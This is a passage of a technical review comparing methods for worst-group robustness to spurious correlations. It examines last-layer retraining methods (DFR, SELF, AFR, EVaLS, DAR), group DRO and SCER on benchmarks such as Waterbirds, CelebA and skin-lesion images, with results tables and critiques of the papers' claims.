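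The difference would matter to someone who later fitted another last layer to biased data. That layer would rely on the spurious attribute more with the first extractor than with the second, for the same reason as in the example with 1,200 noise features. *BiasFlow* (2026) draws this distinction. It accepts that DFR shows ERM can already learn useful core features, and its stress test examines how a later last layer fitted to biased data uses the representation.

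Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO performs well because it improves the last layer, not the features. Their results establish the slightly weaker claim that a better last layer on ERM features is enough to match group DRO. Group DRO could still reach the same accuracy partly by making the spurious attribute less prominent in its features. One could check this by freezing group DRO's feature extractor and fitting a last layer to the original, unbalanced training data with ERM, an experiment that Izmailov and colleagues do not report. If worst-group accuracy fell to the level of ordinary ERM, the features would have contributed little.

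Heat maps of the image regions that influence a network's prediction also can't show whether ERM and group DRO learn different features. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a technique called Grad-CAM to make such maps for Waterbirds. ERM's maps spread over the background, while group DRO's concentrate on parts of the bird. But Grad-CAM highlights the regions that raise a class's score, and that score depends on the last layer. In a ResNet, the usual version of Grad-CAM weights the final feature maps in proportion to the last layer's weights, so two networks with identical features could produce different maps.

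A linear layer on the final features may also miss information the network has learned in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They refit a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

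### Networks trained from scratch

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, find that information is also lost in the step just before the last layer. In many convolutional networks, each final feature is the average of a map over all positions in the image. On Dominoes images with a digit in one half and an object in the other, they found that a single map often responded to both halves, but at different positions. Averaging mixes the two responses into one number, and a new last layer can't separate them.

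They measured this by replacing one half of an image with the same half of another image and recording how much the network's output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the core half and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from replacing the spurious half, the share due to the core feature is

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}$$

The average share was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation. The paper's own method, deep attention reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average over positions with a weighted one. It fits these weights and the last layer to the balanced data and leaves the earlier layers as ERM trained them. This raised the share to 95.2%, so the ERM network already contained the information.

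Chew and Wang also compared the methods without pretraining, training ResNet-18 from random weights on six image datasets. They added DFR's balanced data to the training sets for group DRO and ERM, which removes the advantage DFR had in the original comparison. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the minority groups.

| Method | Dominoes | Spawrious | Waterbirds | Spuco-Animals | CelebA | UrbanCars |
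|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.5 | 89.2 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 90.8 | 73.0 |
| Group DRO | 78.9 | 95.0 | 76.7 | 65.3 | 95.0 | 82.2 |
| DFR | 75.6 | 94.6 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 96.2 | 87.1 |
| DAR | 79.0 | 98.6 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 97.4 | 89.7 |

Group DRO beats DFR on four datasets and loses on two, and their averages differ by half a point. Pretraining and extra data therefore do not fully explain the near tie. On Dominoes and Waterbirds, however, group DRO leads by more than three points, several times the variation between DFR's runs. Better features could explain those leads, but Chew and Wang did not test this by refitting the last layer of the group DRO networks. DAR uses only ERM features, yet it closes the gap on Dominoes and narrows it on Waterbirds, so at least some of group DRO's lead comes from how the network combines its features.

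Other training methods may produce better features than group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any method could improve substantially on ERM's features for a given network. Chew and Wang trained the feature extractor with spectral decoupling on Spuco-Animals, a four-class dataset with misleading backgrounds. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs to encourage the network to learn more than the easiest feature. Both DFR and DAR performed better with the resulting features than with ERM features.

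## Retraining the last layer without group-balanced data

DFR needs group labels for its held-out data so that it can make the groups equal in size. Several later methods retrain the last layer without those labels and still raise worst-group accuracy on most of the benchmarks. Retraining seemed to help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data, which was puzzling.

### An apparent free lunch

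That result comes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, in which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar looked for the best way to use a training set that has no group labels. Their procedure has two steps.

1. Split the training set at random and train the whole network on 95% of it with RWY, which samples the classes equally.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and retrain the last layer on the other 5%, again sampling the classes equally.

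They compared this with RWY on the full training set. They tuned neither procedure, so neither needed group labels, even for model selection. As a further check, they retrained the last layer on data the network had already been trained on. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
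| RWY on all the training data | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 60.2 ± 2.7 |
| RWY on 95%, last layer retrained on the other 5% | 72.4 ± 3.5 | 74.1 ± 2.1 | 64.4 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
| RWY on all the data, last layer retrained on the same data | 71.0 ± 2.5 | 66.9 ± 1.4 | 67.0 ± 1.5 | 61.9 ± 0.8 |

Retraining on the held-out 5% gained 20.5 points on CivilComments and 7.8 on CelebA, although a random split gives the held-out data about the same group proportions as the rest. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar called this a "free lunch" and left its cause an open question. Retraining on data the network had already seen changed the results by less than two points, so the gain depended on new data.

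On MultiNLI, the procedure lost 3.0 points, perhaps because the network needs all the data there. The 95% split shows no gain on Waterbirds, although the paper also claims a substantial one there. That split leaves 5% of the training set for retraining the last layer, which includes only about three waterbirds on land. A second table lists 77.4% for Waterbirds, but that is the best result from four splits, a choice that favours splits that did well by chance.

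### Balancing only the classes

The same paper also tested retraining on half of each validation set. The next table compares three ways of sampling this held-out data. The training set for the network in the first row included the same held-out data.

| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained (RWY) | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 61.4 |
| Retrained without balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
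| Retrained with equal classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| Retrained with equal groups (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

Class-balanced retraining comes close to DFR on the two datasets where balancing the classes also nearly balances the groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class has the same number of land and water backgrounds, so sampling the classes equally balances the groups too. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the groups remain far from balanced, class-balanced retraining trails DFR by 13.3 and 6.1 points.

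Balancing the data mattered much more when retraining the last layer than in the first stage of training. On CelebA, retraining without balancing cut the accuracy of a class-balanced network from 66.3% to 41.9%. A network first trained without any balancing reached 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments after class-balanced retraining, within three points of the results in the table.

In a small experiment on CelebA, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar separated the effect of balancing classes from that of balancing groups. They started with 92 held-out photographs from each group and replaced some of the blond men, the worst group, with blond women, which kept the classes equal. With about two blond men left, retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary ERM. It rose to 78.2% with 23 blond men and 88.7% with all 92. Balancing the classes therefore produced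 more than a third of the total gain with almost no examples from the worst group.

The paper states that a quarter of the worst-group data gives, on average over the four datasets, 67% of the gain over ERM. The percentages in its table average 56%, because that quarter gives only 7% of the gain on Waterbirds.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to get closer to DFR's performance on CelebA and MultiNLI. SELF selects held-out examples that are likely to belong to minority groups. Its main version works as follows.

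1. Train the network and keep a copy from early in training, after 10%, 20% or 50% of the steps.
2. Run both versions on the held-out set, which needs no labels yet, and measure how much their predicted class probabilities differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are the same.
3. Take the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest difference and obtain their class labels.
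4. Fine-tune the last layer on these examples, sampling the classes equally and starting from its existing weights.

A simple linear model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose the score for the correct class is $\alpha$ times the core feature plus $\beta$ times the spurious feature. The trained network has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and the early copy has $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$. In a majority example, both features equal 1, so both versions give a score of 1. In a minority example, the spurious feature is $-1$, so the trained network gives 0.2 and the early copy gives $-0.6$. The size of this gap would be the same if the two versions swapped weights.

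This gives SELF an advantage over Just Train Twice on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training but the two versions still disagree. The paper proves a theorem for this kind of model, assuming both versions have identical features and differ only in how the last layer weights them.

The next table compares ways of selecting the examples. Two of them use the loss, so they need class labels for the whole held-out set. In the dropout version, the second set of predictions comes from the same network with some inputs to the last layer randomly switched off.

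| Selection of held-out examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 65.0 ± 4.0 | 80.5 ± 1.6 |
| Highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 62.7 ± 4.6 |
| Highest loss in the early copy | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 65.8 ± 7.6 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 68.7 ± 3.4 | 69.9 ± 5.2 |
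| Disagreement with the early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 2.1 |

Retraining on points selected by disagreement with the early copy averages 81.7%, compared with 83.0% for DFR in the same paper and 77.9% for class-balanced retraining. It needs at most 500 class labels per dataset. The paper says this is less than 3% of the held-out labels, which is true of the four datasets together (at most 2,000 of 74,355) but not of Waterbirds, where even the smallest selection, 20 of 600 images, is 3.3%.

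Part of SELF's lead over class-balanced retraining has little to do with how it selects examples. On CelebA, retraining on randomly chosen examples gained 6.5 of the 10.2 points, though results varied widely between runs. SELF also benefited from tuning the number of examples, the learning rate and the early copy for worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, while class-balanced retraining used fixed settings. On MultiNLI, random selection gained almost nothing, so the choice of examples mattered there.

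Group balance alone also doesn't explain how well the selected sets work. On CelebA, blond men made up 2% of the examples on which the two versions disagreed most and 25% of those with the highest loss, yet retraining on either set gave about the same worst-group accuracy. The paper suggests that uncertain examples may be more useful than very difficult ones. After fine-tuning on the highest-loss examples from MultiNLI and CivilComments, the last layer still misclassified more than 99% of them.

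### Weighting examples by the first model's errors

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and weight them by how badly the first model does on them. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and retrains its last layer on the other 20%. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class of example $i$, the weight of the example is

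$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poor predictions. With $\gamma = 4$, an example given probability 0.2 for its true class weighs $e^{4(0.9-0.2)}$, or about 16, times as much as one of the same class given 0.9. With $\gamma = 0$, the weights correct only for class size.

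AFR computes the weights once and then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\,\|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the new parameters of the last layer and $\hat\phi$ for the old ones. The penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that it does not neglect the majority groups. Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR doesn't need to stop the first model early, because a fully trained network still makes mistakes on minority examples it has not seen.

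On Waterbirds, the weights come close to balancing the groups. The two minority groups make up 5% of the data but receive 46% of the weight at $\gamma = 4.4$ (31% for waterbirds on land and 15% for landbirds on water). The held-out fifth of the training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, so these few images strongly influence the new last layer.

The table compares AFR with the published results for DFR and group DRO.

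| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 73.4 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

AFR trails DFR by an average of 2.9 points and group DRO by 3.4, with the largest gaps on CelebA, but it fits no parameters to the validation set. When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted DFR to training data, it scored lower than AFR on all four datasets, even though it used group labels. That version retrained the last layer on data already used to train the feature extractor, while AFR holds out separate data for retraining.

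On CelebA, Qiu and colleagues found no value of $\gamma$ that came close to balancing the groups. The first model gives poor predictions for many blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men by 16 to 1, so they take most of the extra weight. When the researchers used group-balanced weights instead, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%. They also trained a neural network to produce balanced weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed. Other methods that reweight the data using only this information probably have the same limit.

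AFR still needs some group labels to choose $\gamma$, because the best value differed between datasets. In runs of 100 steps without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with $\gamma = 2$ and 61.0% with $\gamma = 8$. On Waterbirds, it was 76.2% with $\gamma = 2$ and 84.1% with $\gamma = 8$. But AFR achieved nearly its full gain on Waterbirds when only five validation images had group labels, while DFR overfitted to those five and did worse than ERM. With plenty of labels, DFR did better than AFR on CelebA.

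The method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* uses no group labels. From each class, it selects equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss held-out examples and retrains the last layer on them. High-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority group and low-loss examples from the majority group, so the selection is more balanced than the original data. The method chooses the number of examples using the inferred validation subsets described earlier.

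### Neural collapse, a rejected explanation

Hill and colleagues set out to explain the free lunch. Two of them, LaBonte and Muthukumar, had also worked on the paper that reported it. The team's first hypothesis combined two known effects.

- In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average late in training. The majority group dominates that average, so the last layer would learn a boundary that suits the majority. The features of held-out examples do not collapse in this way.
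- Gradient descent slowly turns an unregularized last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which under some conditions relies on the core feature. Retraining on features that had not collapsed might therefore give a fairer boundary.

To test the first part, they measured the spread of the features within classes relative to the spread between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

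Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would make the quantity zero. On all four benchmarks, it fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

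This measurement may not describe the features that the last layer receives. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for ResNet-50, which is the number of values in its 2,048 final maps, each with 49 positions. The network then averages each map, so the last layer receives only 2,048 features. Those averages could collapse while the maps still varied, for example because birds appear in different parts of the image.

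The evidence against the second part of the hypothesis holds whether or not the features collapse. After ten times the usual number of retraining steps, the last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues also measured the correlation between each group's test accuracy and its smallest margin among correctly classified held-out examples, and found values from $-0.14$ to 0.53. Because the last layer never gets close to the maximum-margin classifier, that classifier's properties can't explain the last layer's accuracy, so the hypothesis fails.

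### Varying the balance in both stages

Their second hypothesis was that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. They tested this in the group-size experiment described earlier, which varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages and kept the classes balanced. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out data.

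Retraining the last layer improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and a lower held-out ratio reduced accuracy. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. A Swin-Tiny transformer showed the same pattern on the two image datasets.

Hill and colleagues summarize the agreement between retraining and ERM with correlation coefficients, which average 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one is as low as 0.35. Each coefficient is based on only five ratios, and the paper lists the coefficients by the ratio in the held-out set. If that ratio was fixed within each coefficient, only the training ratio varied, and a high correlation would mean that the first stage's balance still affects the retrained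 network. The direct comparison of accuracies is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis.

The Waterbirds part of the experiment must also have been very small. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so four equal groups can contain at most 224 images across both stages. The total amount of data was the same at every ratio, so at 0.05 the held-out fifth would contain about one image from each minority group.

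### What explains the earlier gains

Hill and colleagues then retrained the last layer on held-out data with the benchmarks' usual group proportions. For Waterbirds, they took these data from the training set instead of the more balanced validation set. On all four benchmarks, retraining without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. They conclude that retraining on equally imbalanced data does not help by itself, and offer a different explanation for each earlier result.

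The free-lunch procedure had a weak baseline on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues had attributed the decline in worst-group accuracy on these datasets to RWY itself, so retraining had a lot of room to improve a network trained with RWY to the end. Compared with the scores given earlier for RWY with early stopping, the free-lunch procedure scores 2.7 points lower on CelebA and 1.8 points higher on CivilComments.

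On Waterbirds, the large gain from class-balanced retraining came from the better-balanced validation set. The original results already suggested this, since retraining on 5% of the training set brought no gain on Waterbirds. AFR's loss weights implicitly balance the groups, and at $\gamma = 0$ AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining.

Group balance in the held-out set can't fully explain the results on CelebA and CivilComments, because RWY sampled the classes equally in both stages, so the expected group proportions were the same. The stages differed in that the first trained the whole network, which could memorize its training examples, while retraining fitted only a linear layer to examples the feature extractor had not seen. This difference would also explain why retraining on data the network had already seen did not help. Hill and colleagues similarly attribute the decline under RWY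 to how the network trains rather than to the class proportions.

They also suggest that DFR probably sets an upper limit on how well retraining methods without group labels can do. MultiNLI is a likely exception, since equal groups are not the best mix there. SELF with the highest-loss examples from the early copy reached 73.3% on MultiNLI, 2.5 points more than DFR in the same paper.

### What still favours retraining

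Retraining can repair a network whose first stage used a poor balancing method. When Hill and colleagues trained the whole network on CelebA with class upweighting, its worst-group accuracy was very low. Class-balanced retraining raised that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the result for SUBY, the best class-balancing method for full training on that dataset. Retraining therefore removes the need to find the right balancing method for the first stage or to stop training at the right time.

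Retraining only the last layer also needs far fewer labels and much less computing. Only the held-out set needs its group balance improved, whether through group labels, loss weights or disagreement. AFR added an average of 6% to the training time of ERM, while Just Train Twice added 205%. Retraining also works on an existing network, which is useful when repeating the original training would take too much computing.

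The evidence that retraining can beat the best class-balanced training of the whole network is weak. Hill and colleagues tried every combination of balancing methods for the two stages. Three combinations beat all the ERM networks by at least one standard deviation, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments. They tested dozens of combinations with three runs each, so a few such leads could arise by chance.

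## Results beyond the four standard benchmarks

Retraining the last layer can help only if the frozen features already carry enough information about the core feature. They mostly do on the four standard benchmarks, but features learned from other data may carry less of it, and that data may contain unlabelled spurious attributes. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on ImageNet-trained networks, which rely on backgrounds and textures as well as objects.

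### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The background experiment used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, 45,000 training images and 4,050 validation images. In its Mixed-Rand version, each object appears on a random background, so the background doesn't help predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the feature extractor of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted three last layers to its features. One used the original images, one used Mixed-Rand images and one used equal numbers of both.

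The layer fitted to the original images had an accuracy of 92% on objects against a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds, so the features identified most objects, but misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy. Fitting the layer to Mixed-Rand images significantly improved accuracy on objects against random backgrounds, black backgrounds and paintings. The layer fitted to both the original and Mixed-Rand images also kept most of its accuracy on the original photographs. This procedure needs no group labels, but someone has to cut out the objects and paste them onto new backgrounds.

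Last-layer retraining was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. When an object's shape and texture conflict, ImageNet networks usually classify it by texture. Shape bias is the percentage of such images that a network classifies by shape. To raise it, earlier researchers trained networks on Stylized ImageNet, in which each photograph is redone in the style of a painting, which removes the texture information. The table compares training every layer on these images with retraining only the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs.

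| Training images | Layers trained on them | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Stylized | All | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Stylized | Last | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Both | All | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Both | Last | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

Retraining the last layer on stylized images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60 points gained by training the whole network on them. With stylized images and ordinary photographs together, retraining the last layer gained 9.2 points and training the whole network gained 13.3. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the 34.0% shape bias from retraining the last layer on stylized images alone as comparable to the 34.7% of a fully trained network, but that network had also trained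 on ordinary photographs, which make it rely more on texture. On corrupted images, retraining the last layer on both kinds of image gained 0.9 points, while training the whole network on both gained 5.9.

A last layer can give a feature more weight, but it can't make the feature less noisy. Suppose the shape feature is $+a$ for one class and $-a$ for the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier that uses only this feature is right with probability $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying the feature by a weight scales $a$ and $\sigma$ equally, so accuracy doesn't change. If $a = \sigma$, accuracy is 84%. Training the extractor could double $a/\sigma$ and raise accuracy to 98%. DFR can therefore recover a core feature with a weak signal and even weaker noise, but not one that is mostly noise.

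Shape bias is an imperfect measure of what the features contain. One ResNet-50, trained on both ordinary and stylized images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, did better on a segmentation task that should need good shape features, yet its shape bias was only 20.5%, probably because its last layer relied on texture. A last layer fitted only to stylized images is less likely to rely on texture, which is of little use in those images, so its low shape bias of 34.0% probably reflects weak shape information in the extractor.

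### Skin lesions with coloured patches

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR to Waterbirds and to ISIC Skin, a set of 20,394 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. As with the chest drains in the X-ray data, one group is missing, so SUBG can't balance all four groups in the training set and group DRO can't compute a loss for the missing one. Le and colleagues created this group by adding patches to 479 malignant test images and 60 malignant validation images, which gave DFR 60 held-out images per group.

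| Accuracy (%), five runs | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 2.4 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.8 ± 1.4 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 ± 1.4 | 85.8 ± 1.8 |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0 ± 5.2 | 98.6 ± 0.7 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group with the lowest accuracy under ERM. After retraining, the lowest accuracy was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so the gain by the usual definition was 13.3 points. On Waterbirds, the definition matters little because all four groups were above 91% after retraining.

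The group accuracies also suggest that the retrained layer still used the patches, since in both classes it did much better on lesions with a patch than on those without. For benign lesions, this is the original shortcut. For malignant lesions, the layer may have learned to recognize the added patches, since every added patch in the held-out data was on a malignant lesion. Balancing the four groups can't remove that correlation. Le and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which would make 98.6% a misleading estimate of accuracy on real malignant lesions with patches.

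Their own evidence comes from the last layer's weights and from maps of the image regions that activate each feature. The $\ell_1$ penalty set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds. DFR dropped some features that responded to patches or image edges. Of the features it kept with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. A single weight cannot keep such a feature's response to the lesion and discard its response to the patch. Chew and Wang later found the same kind of mixing in artificial images.

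The maps show only a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that their results may not carry over to other datasets. They did not train a model with group DRO on these images, so the study doesn't show whether training the whole network would have removed the reliance on patches.

### More than one spurious attribute

Balancing becomes harder with each additional attribute. Two classes and $k$ yes-or-no attributes make $2^{k+1}$ groups, and the smallest group shrinks quickly. If Waterbirds had a second attribute that agreed with the label in 95% of each existing group, the 56 waterbirds on land would split into about 53 and 3. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes this objection to DFR and similar methods, and adds that so few examples can't represent the variety within a group.

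Correcting for one attribute can make a classifier rely more on another. *ExMap* (2024) tested this on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a second object correlate with the label. Applying DFR to one attribute reduced reliance on it but could increase reliance on the other. Applying DFR to both gave the best overall results, although accuracy gaps still reached 14.2 points.

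*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* compares group DRO with several last-layer methods on UrbanCars, with labels for only one of the two attributes. The paper's own method, EVaLS, retrains on high-loss and low-loss examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Use of group labels | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
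| ERM | None | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 47.4 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 73.1 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer and selection | 79.6 ± 2.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| AFR | Selection | 80.2 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 0.5 |
| SELF | Selection | 83.2 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 1.4 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO on inferred groups | Selection | 76.5 ± 2.6 | 77.2 ± 1.0 | 81.7 ± 0.8 |
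| EVaLS | None | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 |

On UrbanCars, DFR leads group DRO by 6.5 points, and SELF leads DFR by 3.6, a gap more than twice the standard error over three runs. When the methods are compared by how much supervision they use, their ranking is almost the reverse of that on CelebA. An example can have a high loss because either attribute misleads the network, so choosing examples by their errors can correct for an unlabeled attribute, which balancing by a single label can't do. The comparison doesn't include SUBG or RWG.

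The paper tests this explanation on artificial images with two spurious attributes, where the experimenters control both correlations. A photograph in the top half determines the label, and the bottom half shows a digit or an item of clothing in red or green. The kind of object agreed with the label in 75% of images and was annotated, but colour was not. DFR balanced only for the kind of object did much worse than DFR balanced for both attributes. The gap was large at a 95% colour correlation, where the paper reports 34.55% without making clear whether this is the accuracy or the drop in accuracy. EVaLS did better than DFR, and its lead grew with the colour correlation.

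### Inferred and mislabelled groups

When the groups are unknown, one option is to infer them and then run group DRO. The inferred groups in the table come from EIIL, which uses an ERM network's predictions to divide the data into parts with different correlations. Using these instead of the true groups lowered group DRO's accuracy by 14.2 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 61.2%, below ERM's 64.8%. In two of the three MultiNLI classes, the minority group's share differed by less than two percentage points between the inferred parts, so the division contained almost no information about the true groups.

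EVaLS uses the same inferred parts only to select a model, and it lost far less. It came within 4.5 points of DFR on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA. However, most of the competing scores on these two datasets come from earlier papers. EVaLS, like DFR, fits its last layer to validation data.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* measured the effect of wrong group labels on group DRO. The experiment used a two-class version of ColorMNIST in which a quarter of the class labels are wrong, so accuracy is unlikely to go much above 75%. When the inferred groups agreed with the true ones on more than 95% of the data, group DRO's average test accuracy was 68.2%. At about 70% agreement, it fell to 54.6%. Both figures vary by six or seven points between runs. The paper did not test DFR or data balancing with the same wrong labels, so it can't show which method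 tolerates them best.

### Regularizing the features

The same paper, from November 2025, claims that directly shaping the features improves on earlier methods. Its method, SCER, adds two terms to the group DRO loss. Let $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ be the average absolute difference between the mean features of groups with the same class but different spurious attributes. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the corresponding difference between groups with the same attribute but different classes. For a last layer with weights $\beta_j$ for each of $m$ classes, SCER minimizes

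$$L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,S(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,S(\Delta_{\text{core}}), \qquad S(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\beta_j\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\,\beta_j}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The first added term discourages the last layer from using directions in which the spurious attribute varies, and the second rewards it for using directions that separate the classes. The motivation is a theorem for Gaussian features under extreme imbalance, where the worst-group error is $\Phi$ of half the spurious term minus half the core term. The theorem uses signed differences between the group means, while the training loss uses absolute values, so it supports the method only loosely.

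SCER needs group labels for every training example and for model selection. The next table compares its worst-group accuracy with scores that the paper reports from Yang and colleagues without rerunning the methods. ReSample samples the data in equal shares. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift |
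|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSample | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| DFR | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 85.4 ± 0.4 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| SCER | 91.2 ± 0.2 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 76.8 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 1.0 | 86.7 ± 0.8 |

On MetaShift, the three older methods are within 0.2 points of each other, so the near tie on the standard image benchmarks extends to at least one more dataset. SCER leads DFR by 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 1.3 on MetaShift. Its leads are larger on text, at 4.4 points on CivilComments and 8.3 on MultiNLI, where equal groups are a poor target. The MultiNLI lead also depends on a low score for DFR, since Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 74.7%. The SCER paper has no results for SUBG, but compared with the scores of Idrissi and colleagues, SCER would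 lead SUBG by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 5.8 on CelebA, 7.9 on MultiNLI and 2.2 on CivilComments.

SCER's 12.6-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds mostly reflects a weak baseline. In a second comparison, the paper follows the set-up of Izmailov and colleagues and quotes their results for early-stopped group DRO. There, SCER leads by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 2.5 on four-group CivilComments and 4.4 on MultiNLI. Its MultiNLI score of 77.9% is about the same as the best group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues.

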